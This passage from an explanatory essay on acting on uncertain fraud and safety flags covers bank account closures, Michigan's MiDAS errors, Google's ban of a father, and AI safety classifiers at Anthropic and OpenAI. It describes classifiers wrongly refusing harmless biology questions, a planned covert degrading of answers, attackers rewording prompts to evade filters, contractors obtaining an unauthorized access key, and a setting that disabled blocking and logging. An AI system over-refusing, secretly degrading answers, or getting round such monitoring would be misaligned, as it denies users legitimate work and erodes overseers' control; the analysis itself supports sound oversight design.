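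The reporting rule does not require the bank to close the account. An opinion article, American Banker's *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships*, agrees that the law doesn't require this, but argues that regulators increasingly expect a bank that has recognized a risk to act on it, so that a report has become "a trigger for action". The 2025 document, however, told banks that they need not review an account separately after filing a report to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. FinCEN has since proposed a rule that aims to reduce inappropriate account closures, according to PolicyRisk (2026), a site that summarizes regulations.

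A bank that closed every account it reported would be using a standard meant for passing on information to justify a much more harmful action. If it reported customers at a 10% chance of crime, 90 of every 100 closed accounts would belong to innocent people.

### What the bank may tell the customer

A bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about her. Disclosure could warn a suspect, discourage banks from reporting or endanger the employees who file reports, according to FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). Regulators issued the statement in September, after respondents to a consultation on payment fraud asked what banks could safely say.

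The secrecy covers the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the facts behind it. A bank may discuss the date, amount and parties to a payment. It may also tell a customer that it declined a payment or is closing her account because of suspected fraud, even if she could guess from the facts that it had filed a report. It can ask where her money came from, or warn her about schemes that recruit people to pass on stolen money, who sometimes don't know it is stolen.

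The statement permits explanations but doesn't require them. Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that regulators should require them. An explanation would give the customer a chance to correct a mistake about the payment, though she still couldn't contest a report she didn't know existed.

The need to keep reports secret is itself a reason to decide account closures separately. If a bank closed every account it reported and no others, customers could infer from a closure that the bank had filed a report. They can't draw that conclusion if the bank also closes accounts for other reasons and leaves many reported accounts open.

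### When police want the account left open

Police sometimes want an account to stay open when the bank would rather close it. In an example from Civic Research Institute's *When Law Enforcement Requests That a Suspicious Account Remain Open* (2007), a bank has reported an account and plans to close it. Investigators ask the bank to wait because they expect the holder would then move the money to an offshore bank, where they couldn't monitor it.

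FinCEN's *Requests by Law Enforcement for Financial Institutions to Maintain Accounts* (2007) lets a bank decide whether to keep an account open at law enforcement's request, but advises it to ask for a written request that gives a purpose and lasts no more than six months. Law enforcement can renew the request when it expires. If the bank learns of an investigation another way, such as through a subpoena, FinCEN recommends that it tell law enforcement before deciding whether to close the account. The bank must keep reporting any suspicious activity while the account stays open.

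A bank that agreed to such a request could once have worried that regulators would punish it for serving a suspected criminal. Under a 2021 law, the U.S. Code's *Safe harbor with respect to keep open directives*, regulators may not act against a bank solely for keeping an account open as requested, and the bank isn't liable under that chapter of banking law for doing so. A federal agency must notify FinCEN before making the request, and a state or local agency needs FinCEN's agreement. The law does not mention claims by people who lose money through the account while it stays open.

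For most of the actions in the table, stronger evidence of fraud strengthens the case for acting. But when a bank is nearly certain of a crime, it has more reason to close the account, while the police may have more reason to leave it open and watch it. Raising or lowering the threshold can't resolve this conflict, so someone has to compare the value of the investigation with the harm the account holder could do while it continues.

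### Notice of closure in Britain

In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) sets rules for account closures under open-ended contracts made on or after April 28, 2026. A bank must give the customer 90 days' notice, explain its reasons in enough detail for them to understand, and tell them how to complain. Customers with older contracts still get two months' notice if their contract lets the bank end it, but the duty to give reasons doesn't cover them.

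Giving notice before closing an account makes a wrongful closure less harmful but gives a fraudster more time. In the example above, suppose that 90 days' notice cuts the cost of wrongly closing an account from $6,000 to $1,000, and that a fraudster would do $300 of damage in that time. Closing with notice is then better than leaving the account open when the chance of fraud is above 45%. Closing immediately requires much stronger evidence, because it is better than giving notice only when the chance of fraud is above 94%.

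The regulations let a bank skip the notice if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone has used the account in connection with a serious crime. The government's earlier draft set a higher standard, reasonable belief. According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025), the ministry lowered the standard after the industry objected that belief would be too hard to establish, given the thresholds in financial crime law. The standard for closure without notice, the harshest kind, is now close to the one American banks use for filing a report.

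The industry's position is easier to defend when the suspected crime could do a lot of damage. If a criminal could do $30,000 of damage during the notice period instead of $300, immediate closure would be the better choice at any probability above 14%. But the exception covers any listed serious crime, however small the likely damage. It also removes the duty to give reasons, although the regulations already let a bank withhold them when another law forbids disclosure.

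### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used one computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to detect fraud, decide that it had occurred and start collecting money. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS issued findings that people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with interest and penalties, and took the money from people's wages and tax refunds. State law set the penalty at 400% (Associated Press, 2017), so a claimant with $1,000 in disputed benefits could owe $5,000 before interest.

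Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the most widely quoted figure for its errors, which is that 93% of findings were wrong in a partial review of about 22,000 cases the computer had decided alone. The final review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 computer-only findings. These figures leave out penalties that people had already appealed, which the agency did not review.

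If the reversals were right, about 15% of the computer-only findings were correct. Acting on a flag that weak makes sense only if missing a fraud is at least 5.7 times as bad as accusing someone falsely. That could easily be true when the flag leads to a letter asking a claimant to explain a discrepancy in her records, but it is very hard to believe when the flag leads to a fivefold debt collected from the wages of someone who has recently been out of work.

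Many fraud findings were reversed even when staff were involved. WKAR (2017) put total reversals at about 44,000. Subtracting the computer-only reversals leaves about 10,000 among the 22,589 cases in which staff had some part, or 44%. Those cases may have differed from the computer-only cases, so the gap between 44% and the computer-only rate of 85% doesn't measure the effect of human review. Even 44% is a terrible error rate for fraud accusations. The agency has required trained staff to review every potential fraud case since August 2015, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017).

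WKAR reported that the state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people in July 2017. By early 2019 the state had refunded $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 residents, an average of about $520 each, and was still looking for about 500 others, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). A refund that arrives years later can't undo a missed rent payment or a debt taken on to cover the rent.

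Three recipients sought more than the return of their money, arguing before the Michigan Supreme Court that the agency had violated their right to due process. In 2022, the court ruled that people can, in most circumstances, sue the state for money when its officers violate their rights under the Michigan constitution, according to ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*. The ruling may give an agency a financial reason to count false positives, but it came about seven years after the automated findings ended.

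### A father's photographs

Google scans images backed up from phones for evidence of child sexual abuse. In February 2021 a San Francisco father photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track an infection, and a nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) calls him Mark. Google's software flagged the photographs, and its procedure was to have a human moderator confirm such flags.

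Two days after Mark took the pictures, Google disabled his account. The company also reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as federal law requires when a company finds abuse material. Within a week of the photographs, San Francisco police had searched his Google data under a warrant.

When Google shut Mark out of his account, he lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company, and without the number or the email address he couldn't receive the security codes for his other accounts. Google had reported him to the police, but when the investigator tried to reach him, neither the number nor the address worked.

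The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". Mark learned of the police investigation from a letter in December 2021, and when he phoned the investigator, he heard that the case was closed. He asked the investigator to tell Google, but the investigator said there was nothing he could do. Mark then sent Google the police report, and Google again refused to restore his account. Cassio, a father in Houston, had a similar experience that year. He showed a detective his messages to the pediatrician and the police soon cleared him, but Google kept his account closed.

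Google stood by both decisions. It told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's pictures, and that a later search had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought this was probably a family moment he had filmed one morning. The police finding that no crime occurred was strong evidence that he had kept to Google's rules, though not proof, since those rules can forbid things that are legal. The police had everything in the account and had considered where the pictures came from, which a moderator can't tell by looking at an image. Google's flag had started the police inquiry, but the result had no effect on the ban.

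In 2021 Google made more than 600,000 such reports and disabled more than 270,000 accounts. Jasper (2022), in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, describes the company's false positive rate as "incredibly low" but gives no figure. If one closure in 1,000 were mistaken, 270 people would have wrongly lost their accounts. Successes are also hard to count, because the national center said it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021, a total that included both fathers' sons.

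Jasper, a Google vice president, promised in October 2022 that users could submit documents from the police and other professionals with an appeal. This would let evidence from one decision inform the other. But neither father recovered his account, according to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*, though one got back some of the data that Google had given the police. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes a follow-up report on a Colorado mother whose nine-year-old had uploaded a video of himself dancing naked. She waited four months for her account, which Google restored only after the newspaper asked about the case.

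Google now describes a more graduated policy. Depending on how serious the violation is, it may warn the user, restrict some services or disable the whole account, and it reviews up to two appeals. As the policy is written, Google no longer has to disable an account when it makes a report to the authorities.

### The case for acting on several fronts at once

Institutions have good reasons to act quickly and in more than one way. Declining one payment leaves a thief free to try another, so the bank may also need to freeze the account. A freeze protects only that bank's customers, but a report may help police find the people behind a series of thefts. Fraudsters also move between banks, and FinCEN clarified in June 2026 that banks can share fraud data in real time (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). The Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, welcomed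 this but wants Congress to put the protection for sharing into law.

Missed fraud can also be very expensive. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the Michigan agency that had run MiDAS paid up to $8.5 billion in fraudulent claims between March 2020 and September 2021, during the pandemic. It avoided paying an estimated $43.7 billion more. If the agency had responded to the MiDAS failure by ignoring its fraud alerts, it would have lost far more than the $20.8 million it had to refund.

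Google's argument is about children rather than money. Jasper writes that detecting new images quickly makes it more likely that someone will identify and protect a child who is being abused now. Dave Willner, who has worked on safety at several technology companies, pointed out in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald that pedophiles also collect and share pictures that parents took innocently. Both points support removing a flagged image at once, and perhaps stopping the account from sharing anything, while a reviewer investigates.

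Speed is a weaker argument for actions the institution can't easily undo. Google could have blocked Mark from sharing pictures without cutting off his phone number, and kept his files until the police finished investigating. A bank that freezes a suspicious payment has time to hear from the customer before deciding whether to close her account. Michigan had to stop false claims before it paid them, but it could have waited for someone to read the file before collecting penalties on benefits it had already paid.

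## What follows when an AI safety classifier flags a request?

Google had a person check Mark's photographs before it closed his account. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It screens every request to the model, so software called a safety classifier has to make the first decision alone. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks Fable 5 for help in a restricted area, or when the model produces something harmful. A flag can lead to a refusal, an answer from a weaker model, a record for human reviewers or a charge on the customer's bill.

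### Refusals by the classifier and by the model

A model can also refuse a request itself, because it has been trained to turn some down. A classifier is separate from the model, so Anthropic can adjust it without retraining the model, and it can block a request that the model would have answered. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that developers who build on Claude get the same signal, "refusal", in both cases, but a classifier's refusal usually names a category as well. Developers do not see a score.

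Because the classifier is separate from the model, a company can offer the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations can use. The difference, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), is that Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers. OpenAI's cyber classifiers can also be switched off, as they were when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the company's GPT-5.6-Sol model in July 2026.

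Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of classifier refusal.

| Category | What it should catch | Harmless requests that can set it off | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Help with malware or with exploiting software flaws | Ordinary security work | No |
| Biology | Dangerous lab methods | Useful life science work | Yes |
| Frontier AI development | Help in building competing AI models | Ordinary machine learning work | Yes |
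| Reasoning extraction | Attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning | A prompt with a scratchpad for the model to fill in | Yes |
| General harms | Other breaches of the usage policy | Other harmless work | No |

When a classifier misses a request, the harm can be far greater in some categories than in others. Answering a missed biology request could help someone make a weapon, while answering a missed request about AI development may only help a competitor break Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic therefore sets safeguards separately for each model and category.

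According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A web page the user has never seen can therefore trigger a flag.

### Why a weaker answer allows a lower threshold

When the biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system can fall back to Claude Opus 5, which knows less about dangerous biology. Flagged cyber requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, the fallback happens automatically unless the user has turned it off, and a notice shows which model answered. Developers who use the API have to set up fallbacks themselves, or their users get a refusal.

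Falling back to a weaker model reduces the harm from a false positive, because the user still gets an answer. It also leaves some harm when the flag is right, because the weaker model may still help a little. Suppose the harms are as follows.

| Response | Cost if the request is harmless | Cost if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | 10,000 |
| Fallback | 2 | 500 |
| Refusal | 10 | 0 |

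If the company can only answer or refuse, it should refuse when the chance of danger is above 0.1%. With a fallback available, it should use the fallback from about 0.02%, a fifth of that threshold, and refuse outright only above 1.6%. Among 10,000 requests that each have a 0.05% chance of being dangerous, about 5 are expected to be dangerous. The expected loss is 50,000 if the company answers them all, 99,950 if it refuses them all, and 22,490 if it uses the fallback for them all.

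These figures are invented, but they show why a company might want a broad classifier for fallbacks and a much narrower one for refusals. Anthropic's documentation allows for both fallbacks and refusals, depending on the category. For reasoning extraction, Anthropic recommends no fallback model and tells developers to rewrite the prompt.

The harm from a mistaken fallback can grow, however, because one flag may affect more than one answer. In the apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and then the message that caused the flag may set off the classifier again. For developers who have set up fallbacks on Anthropic's servers, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. If that model is overloaded, the user gets the refusal after all.

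In June, Anthropic planned another response to requests about frontier AI development. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful, without telling the user, by changing the prompt or steering the model's internal computations. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Someone flagged by mistake might have unknowingly relied on a poor answer. Anthropic now lists frontier AI development among the tasks that lead to a visible fallback.

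### How many flags are mistakes?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would produce many false positives. It accepted them because a miss could be catastrophic and dangerous biology often resembles useful biology. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Holding the model back for weeks or months while the classifier improved would have denied it to people who never ask about biology. This is a strong argument for launching with a fallback, though it is less persuasive for a medical student who wanted the best model.

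Anthropic also said that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. This figure includes correct fallbacks, so it isn't an error rate. It also includes sessions from people who were unlikely to trigger a classifier. If 40 of 1,000 sessions have a fallback, the overall rate is 4%, but if all 40 are among the 100 sessions that touch on biology or security, the rate for those sessions is 40%.

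An outside test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, looked at single questions instead. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for AI models, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Each question went to Fable 5 in a fresh session with an instruction to reply with only a letter.

| Subject | What the testers expected | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | No reason to block | 0 of 45 |
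| High-school biology | Harmless but close to a restricted area | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | Harmless but close to a restricted area | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | Harmless but close to a restricted area | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | Some blocks | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | Some blocks | 0 of 15 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards, not from how the testers asked. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes.

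The test's overall false positive rate was 36% (43 of 120). That count includes 11 blocked virology questions, although the testers had expected some blocks in that subject. The rate also depends on the mix of subjects, and more philosophy questions would have lowered it. The results by group are more informative. The classifier clearly erred in blocking 32 of the 45 questions near biology and chemistry (71%), and it blocked none of the 45 unrelated questions. With only 45 questions, though, the true rate for unrelated subjects could be as high as about 7%.

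Whether the virology blocks were mistakes depends on what the classifier is supposed to detect. If it is supposed to detect real misuse, all 11 blocks were false positives, because an exam question about viruses doesn't help anyone build a weapon. But Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive only when the request falls outside the classifier's intended scope, which deliberately includes virology. A classifier could therefore have almost no false positives by Anthropic's count and still block thousands of honest virologists.

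On August 7 Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. The company rewrote the rules that define restricted content, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. This is better than only raising the threshold, which would have let through more dangerous requests along with the harmless ones. But the 85% counts all fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many of the requests that now get through are harmless. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could serve good or bad ends, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate.

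The update also left a safety margin, so the classifier still flags some requests that are very likely harmless. Someone asking about her lab results should now usually get an answer from Fable 5, while a drug developer still gets one from Opus 5, as Anthropic intends.

### Charging for a blocked request

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. By September 2026 it had begun charging for those blocked for biology, frontier AI development or reasoning extraction. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. If blocked requests are free, only rate limits hold back an attacker who tries thousands of rewordings to find one that the classifier misses.

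The change makes a false positive more expensive. Before, a customer whose request was wrongly blocked lost some time and perhaps got a weaker answer. Now she also pays for the blocked request at Fable 5's rates, and if she uses a fallback, she pays for that too. Anthropic gives most customers a credit so that they don't pay twice to store the conversation for reuse, but the credit doesn't refund the blocked request. The charge is trivial for a short question but could matter to a company whose software sends the model long documents all day.

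Blocking and charging have opposite error costs, at least for biology. Failing to block a dangerous request could be disastrous, but failing to charge for a blocked one only gives the attacker a free attempt. Suppose charging a harmless customer does 2 units of harm, in money and annoyance, and giving an attacker a free attempt does 3. Charging is then worthwhile only when a blocked request has at least a 40% chance of being an attack, which is hundreds of times the threshold for blocking in the earlier example.

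Anthropic applies the charge only in categories where it measures few false positives. It leaves out cyber, where it warns Fable 5 users to expect frequent fallbacks even though the model can help with routine security tasks. This limit matters because it spares many of the people a broad classifier is most likely to flag by mistake. The timing also helps, because a biology charge in June would have applied to people asking about giraffes.

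A low false positive rate doesn't guarantee that most charges are deserved. Suppose 100 of a million biology requests are attacks and the classifier catches 90. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests, about 1,000 harmless requests incur the charge and the precision is only 8%. At an error rate of 0.01%, the precision would be 47%, just above the 40% needed. Anthropic's developer page refers to "low volumes" of false positives and its help page to the lowest false positive rates, but neither gives the share of charges that are mistaken. Because virology is in scope, Anthropic doesn't count an honest virologist's blocked question as a mistake in its figures, even though she is charged for it.

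The limit is also crude, because a request that barely sets off the biology classifier is charged on the same terms as a blatant attempt to get a weapon recipe. Anthropic could charge only for requests that score above a higher threshold within each category, or only after repeated blocks. It has said it may change the list of categories as it measures its errors.

### Access for people Anthropic has checked

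A classifier that reads only the conversation often can't distinguish a security engineer from a criminal, because both may ask how to exploit the same flaw. Anthropic addresses this by collecting evidence about the person. Its *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved users models with fewer blocks, at three levels (Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access). Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government together review every organization in depth. Anthropic has a similar program for life scientists and offers its newer model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, to vetted organizations through these programs.

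Verifying a user can change the right decision without changing the threshold, as the bank's identity check does for a suspicious payment. Suppose 1 in 1,000 unverified people who ask for help testing an exploit are attackers, but only 1 in 100,000 verified users are. A company that blocks requests when the chance that the user is an attacker exceeds 1 in 2,000 should refuse the unverified users and answer the verified ones.

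The checks also have drawbacks. Anthropic aims to decide on an application within seven business days, which is slow for a company under attack. It takes a more cautious approach to organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it may turn down an applicant whose identity it can't confirm. Some harmless people will therefore remain blocked because they can't prove they are harmless.

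Users who face fewer blocks are also monitored more closely. The program requires Anthropic to keep users' data and, by default, to have people review automated flags. Most customers of Amazon's Bedrock cloud service can't join because Bedrock doesn't yet support such reviews. Anthropic makes an exception for organizations already exempt from data retention.

Monitoring makes sense even for trustworthy users, because someone can steal their accounts. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a stolen account or access key against the customer who owned it, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Because a single step in a cyberattack or weapons project can look harmless, Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, although some customers chose its service on the understanding that it would keep nothing.

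### One setting that turned off two safeguards

Blocking is the wrong response in some work, such as red-teaming, where people test a model's safeguards and have to see how it answers dangerous questions. Recording what the classifier flagged has different costs, but for eleven months Anthropic had a single setting that turned off both blocking and recording. Anthropic disclosed this on August 14 in its *Risk Report* (2026), and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a detailed account.

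From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had access to Claude models through platforms that collect human feedback for Anthropic. Outside vendors vetted them, often without screening that could stop even a threat actor with modest resources. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Their traffic carried a setting meant only for internal use, which kept the biology classifiers from blocking anything and turned off the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". This affected about 133 million exchanges.

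Anthropic could review the transcripts later because it still had them. It used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to read everything the people had written and flag harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had both good and bad uses.

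This is less reassuring about the red-teamers than about the 62. The risk report concedes that a vendor could probably have hired a threat actor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's questions would have looked like part of the job. Finding no misuse in a random 30 of the 378 transcripts is still consistent with misuse in about 35 of the others. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 to flag transcripts, so staff could find misuse it had missed only by chance.

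Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and building a weapon would take sustained help over weeks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is skeptical of that reasoning in general. Someone stuck at one step might need only one answer. Still, a review that found no clear misuse is better evidence than either argument about conversation length. Anthropic worried more that the discovery showed an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, because its report that month had not considered the feedback platforms.

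Blocking and recording needed separate switches because turning off one makes the other more valuable. Suppose that recording and reviewing a harmless flag costs 1. If the classifier has blocked the request, failing to record a real attempt might cost 50, because the person got no help but may try again. Recording is then worthwhile above a 2% chance of misuse. If blocking is off, the person may have received a dangerous answer, so failing to record the attempt might cost 1,000, and the threshold falls to 0.1%. Anthropic should therefore have recorded a larger share of flags for the contractors than for ordinary users, but the setting prevented it from recording any of the contractors' flags.

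Logging flags can also do harm, since reviewers may read private conversations and a false flag can make an innocent person look suspicious. But these red-teamers were doing paid work on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic kept their transcripts anyway, so turning off flag logging gave them little extra privacy. A separate setting for them could have let the model answer their requests while still sending flagged conversations to someone who knew what each exercise was meant to test.

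On the same platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to get an access key for models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, again without biology blocking. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check their own systems for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

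## When should a flagged conversation lead to a ban or a report to the police?

A flag on a biology question usually leads to a weaker answer, but when a classifier flags a conversation about shooting people, the company has to decide whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police. A needless ban takes away a useful service. A needless report can send armed officers to someone's home, while failing to report a real threat can leave people dead. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had to make both decisions about one user in June 2025.

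### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*. Later that month, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier (O'Leary, 2026).

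OpenAI's software had flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police. A ban requires a violation of the company's usage policy, while a report to the police at the time required "credible and imminent planning" of violence. The reviewers found a violation but no such planning, so OpenAI closed the account and did not contact the police.

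A ban depends on what someone has done on the service, while a referral to the police depends on what they may do next. A user who keeps asking for gory threats to send to a celebrity may break the rules without planning to hurt anyone. The two decisions therefore had separate thresholds, even though they used the same flag, and this account fell between those thresholds.

If OpenAI had used the same threshold for bans and police reports, it would have had to report every user it banned or keep serving many of the people it now bans. Reporting every ban would overwhelm the police. Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is about 63,000 a day, and most of those bans probably had nothing to do with violence.

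OpenAI's threshold for referrals was in the wrong place even though it was separate from the one for bans. O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria, according to the letter. The company knew how the case had ended when it made that claim, so the claim is weak evidence of how reviewers would treat a similar account whose owner has not yet hurt anyone.

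OpenAI had begun this revision "several months" before the letter, so perhaps before the attack. But new criteria help only when someone applies them to an account, and the letter doesn't mention reviewing earlier bans. A company that loosens its referral standard should probably review the accounts it recently banned for violence, since those users are the most likely to meet the new standard.

OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and periodic checks on the thresholds its software uses to detect possible violence. Those thresholds affect both bans and police reports, because reviewers cannot act on conversations they never see. The software's threshold should therefore suit the least consequential step, which is having a person read the conversation, and should be much lower than the standard for a ban or a referral.

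### What a ban does to later warnings

After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. The company's system for recognizing banned users who return had missed it. O'Leary doesn't say when the attacker opened the second account or what it contained, so readers can't tell from the letter whether the account held a warning that OpenAI could have acted on.

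Still, the case shows that when a company bans someone who may be dangerous, it may lose sight of them. Suppose that half of the users who plan violence would eventually write something clear enough to report if the company kept their accounts open and had reviewers watch them. Suppose also that 60% return with a new account after a ban, and the company recognizes a third of those. It can then watch only 20% of the original group, and if half of those give a clear warning, that is 10% of the group, down from 50%. The unrecognized accounts can still set off flags, but reviewers won't know about the earlier ban, which would have been important evidence.

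Leaving the account open also has risks. The model might help with the attack, although it could refuse specific requests while the user kept access to everything else. Reviewers would also have to read the private conversations of many people who were never going to hurt anyone. Banks sometimes keep a suspicious account open because investigators ask them to, but an AI company that watched a user on its own initiative would have no investigator to act on what it saw.

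A ban also makes a decision not to call the police harder to correct, because reviewers may see no new messages that could change their minds. So if a company is going to ban someone for violent content, it should report them on somewhat weaker evidence than it would require for a user it could keep monitoring.

OpenAI has since added milder responses. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Ending a chat with a crime novelist by mistake does little harm, so the threshold for doing so can be low. A pause interrupts whatever help the user was getting, and the company still knows whose account it is.

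### Ten million users and 100 plans

Violent plans are rare, so even an excellent classifier flags mostly harmless people. Suppose a service has 10 million users and 100 of them are planning violence. A classifier flags 99 of them and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then read every flagged conversation and uphold 90% of the true flags and 0.9% of the false ones.

| Stage | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Precision |
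|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 9,999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the classifier | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Kept by reviewers | 89 | 90 | 50% |

If the classifier's flag led straight to a police report, officers would get about 100 needless reports for every useful one. With review first, they would get about one needless report for every useful one. Review drops ten of the 99 planners the classifier caught, but it also removes 9,910 innocent people from the list.

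The last row assumes that reviewers' errors are independent of the classifier's, meaning that reviewers are no more likely to misjudge a harmless conversation when the classifier has wrongly flagged it. That may well be false, because both read the same words, and a furious joke can look like a threat to both. If reviewers kept 9% of the false flags instead of 0.9%, they would pass on 900 harmless people along with the 89 planners, and precision would fall from 50% to 9%. Both may also miss the same person if that person writes vaguely. To know its real precision, a company has to measure how reviewers perform on flagged conversations, since they could do much better on ordinary ones.

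More flexible criteria of the kind OpenAI adopted would change the last row again. Suppose reviewers using them kept 97% of the true flags but also 5% of the false ones. The company would then report 96 planners and 500 other people, for a precision of 16%. But only 7 of those planners and 410 of the others come from the looser criteria, so fewer than 2% of the extra people reported are planners. The change is worthwhile only if missing a planner is at least about 59 times as bad as reporting someone needlessly, which could easily be true for a school shooting.

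This assumes the company has enough reviewers to read 10,099 conversations in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. If reviewers could read only a fifth of the flags, chosen at random, they would find about 18 planners instead of 89. Reading the highest scores first should help, but the number of reviewers would then set the threshold, just as the number of places sets it at a full shelter.

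### What OpenAI's 200 referrals leave out

OpenAI described its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Trained staff read flagged conversations in context, including the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the overall risk. OpenAI tells the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal a ban, but the post describes no way to contest a report to the police.

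OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It didn't give the number of users or conversations behind the figure, the countries involved, the number of arrests or charges, or the total for any earlier quarter (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). So the figure isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI refers more people than it did before Tumbler Ridge, or how many of the referrals were mistaken.

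The reviewers in the example referred 179 people per 10 million users. At that rate, a service with 500 million users would refer about 9,000, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's total of just over 200 could mean that very few people discuss violent plans with ChatGPT, that the system misses most of those who do, or that reviewers refer only the clearest cases.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

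If he spent 54 days in custody before August 13, his detention began around June 20. OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter started, so he isn't one of the 200. His case may still be a good example of what referrals can do, but it doesn't show how the third quarter's referrals turned out.

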